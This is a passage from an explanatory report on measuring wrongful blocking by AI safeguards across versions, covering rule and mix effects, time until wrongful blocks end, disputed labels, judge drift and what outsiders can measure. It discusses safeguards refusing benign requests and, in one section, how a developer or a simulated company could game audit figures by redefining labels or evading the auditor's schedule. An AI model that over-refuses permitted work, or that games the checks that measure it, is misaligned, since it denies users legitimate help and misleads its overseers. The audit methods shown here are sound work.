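Rule effect = sum, over each kind of request, of (average share of traffic × change in block rate)

Mix effect = sum, over each kind of request, of (average block rate × change in share of traffic)

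Each average is the midpoint between the old figure and the new one. Suppose that the developer replaces version 1 with version 2, and that borderline requests fall from 10 to 5 percent of traffic at the same time:

| Label | Share of traffic | Block rate | Rule effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 89.9% to 94.9% | 2% to 8% | +5.54 points | +0.25 points |
| Borderline | 10% to 5% | 40% to 60% | +1.50 points | −2.50 points |
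| Harmful | 0.1% to 0.1% | 93.3% to 95.3% | +0.00 points | 0 |
| Total | | | +7.05 points | −2.25 points |

The total block rate rises 4.8 points, from 5.9 to 10.7 percent. The new version alone would have added about 7 points, but people asked fewer borderline questions, which offset part of the increase. Similar offsets occur in real data. According to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, the yearly rate of dengue rose by about 25 cases per 100,000 people. Higher risk at each age added 44 cases per 100,000, while changes in the population's age structure subtracted 19.

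The two effects may not be independent. Researchers with borderline questions might have left because version 2 kept blocking them, in which case the new rules caused the fall in their share. For example, for one conversation in *RAW*, the study's statistical model predicted a 29 percent chance that the user would re-engage after an answer, but only 3 percent after a refusal. That is a prediction for a single conversation, but a developer who sees blocks fall should check whether previously blocked users have left.

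The split can also mislead if the kinds of request are too broad. If benign requests within one kind shift from homework to virology, more of them will be blocked even under the old rules, and the formula will count this as a rule effect. Narrower kinds reduce the problem, but some may then appear in only one of the two periods. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, explain that a model's treatment of inputs can be compared only where both periods contain similar ones.

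A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version and running it on the new requests. The difference between the two versions' block rates on those requests directly measures the rule effect. In the example, the effect would be 6.7 points on the new requests and 7.4 on the old ones, and Kitagawa's formula gives the midpoint.

### How long wrongful blocks last

The last measure follows each wrongful block until it ends:

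Median time to release = the time by which half of all wrongful blocks have ended

The tester resubmits the 40 newly blocked benign requests to the safeguard every month. Ten are unblocked after one month and eight more after three, while 22 are still blocked after six. The median time to unblocking is therefore more than six months. Calculating it from only the 18 unblocked requests would give one month, which is badly misleading because it leaves out more than half of the 40.

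Recording the remaining 22 as six months each and taking an average would also make the blocks look shorter than they are. The median is safer because, once half the blocks have ended, it doesn't depend on how long the rest last. Until then, the tester can only report a minimum and keep testing. Some requests may be released and then blocked again, so the tester should decide in advance how many months in a row a request must go unblocked to count as released.

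### Labels that people dispute

These measures depend on someone's judgement of which requests are acceptable or what the definition covers. That judgement can change between tests, so a tester who relabels the panel each time can't tell whether a change in the results comes from a new safeguard or from the new labels. The first labels should therefore stay the same, even after people find mistakes in them.

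Frozen labels can also be wrong, so several raters should label the panel again later, without knowing which version blocked what. Suppose that three raters move 50 borderline requests to benign, of which version 1 had blocked 15 and version 2 blocks 30:

| Result | First labels | Later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 overblocking rate | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Version 2 overblocking rate | 8.0% | 12.0% |
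| Price on the panel | 12 | 17 |

The tester should report both columns. Both show that overblocking rose here, so the dispute affects only the size of the rise. If one showed a rise and the other a fall, the result would depend on whose labels one accepts.

The judge that decides whether an answer is a refusal needs the same care. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of AI models review the same research papers. With one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. Changing the instructions moved each model's results by at most 25 percentage points, and the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points.

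*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that if a new judge scores every answer lower but keeps the answers in the same order, the tester can convert old scores into new ones. If the order changes, no conversion will work, and the new judge has to score the old answers again.

Even a judge that never changes can make growth look smaller than it is. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. With a J of 0.61, like that of one judge in their examples, the 6-point rise in benign blocks would appear as about 3.7 points.

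Judges can disagree without much affecting the count of refusals. In *RefusalBench*, the three judges all gave different labels to 257 answers, but in 256 of those cases they disagreed mostly about the kind of refusal.

### How a developer could improve its figures

Once regulators or customers rely on these measures, a developer has a reason to make its results look better. The easiest way is to change a definition. Suppose the developer of version 2 rewrites its rules so that 30 of the 48 blocked benign requests count as harmful. The overblocking rate falls from 8 percent to 3.2 percent (18 of 570), and J rises to 0.93, above version 1's 0.913, though the safeguard still blocks the same requests. Frozen labels prevent this because the 30 requests stay labeled as benign.

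A developer can also choose what counts as a refusal. Across the models in *RefusalBench*, the refusal rate was 30.2 percent if only clear refusals counted, and 47.3 percent if partial and unresponsive answers also counted. Either figure is defensible, so a developer could switch between them to its own advantage.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. A company that knew which rounds the auditor would check reported honestly in those and added 5 percentage points in the rest, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor kept a random schedule private, it always caught a company that added 5 points every round, after 1.3 rounds on average.

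The simulated company could also avoid detection by using small samples. With 1,000 cases behind a report, the auditor could detect a gap of about 3 points, but with 100 cases the gap had to reach almost 10. A company that cut its sample could therefore hide the same 5-point gap indefinitely. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first check, but it would also flag an honest report about a small group. This is a problem for the group ratio because some of the people most affected by overblocking belong to small groups. Combining several months of data would be better than excluding them.

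These results come from a simulation with invented numbers, and Burnat and Davidson present no evidence that real companies behave this way. Still, the remedies take little effort. An auditor can set the definitions before seeing any results, require enough requests for each subject, and test on dates that the developer doesn't know. Surprise tests matter especially for AI safeguards, because a developer could loosen a threshold for a week without releasing a new model.

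### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with access to both versions can run a panel, but some of the measures need records that only the developer has:

| Measure | What an outsider can do | What needs the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked minus newly released | Calculate it on a panel | The same count for real requests |
| Price | Calculate it on a panel | The base rate and block rates in real traffic |
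| Change in Youden's J | Calculate it on a panel | Block rates for real harmful and benign requests |
| Share within the definition | Calculate it on a panel if the definition is public | A random sample of real blocks |
| New blocks per seed | Estimate it if a seed becomes public | The list of seeds and the training history |
| Group ratio | Calculate it for topics | Any comparison between groups of users |
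| Rule and mix effects | Estimate only the rule effect, on a panel | Shares of traffic and block rates for each kind of request |
| Median time to release | Retest a panel regularly | Dates for wrongful blocks on real users |

Developers' records have gaps too, because a developer may not know which users belong to a group, or want to ask them.

An outsider's result also applies only to the interface they tested. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version gave a score without objection through the API. A panel run through the API would have recorded no refusals, however many ordinary users encountered them.

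Developers could supply much of the missing data without revealing anyone's requests. Kitagawa's method requires only the shares and rates for each kind of request, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so a company could publish a short table every month. To show the effect on harmless traffic, it would also need to estimate how many requests were harmful and explain how its staff judged them.
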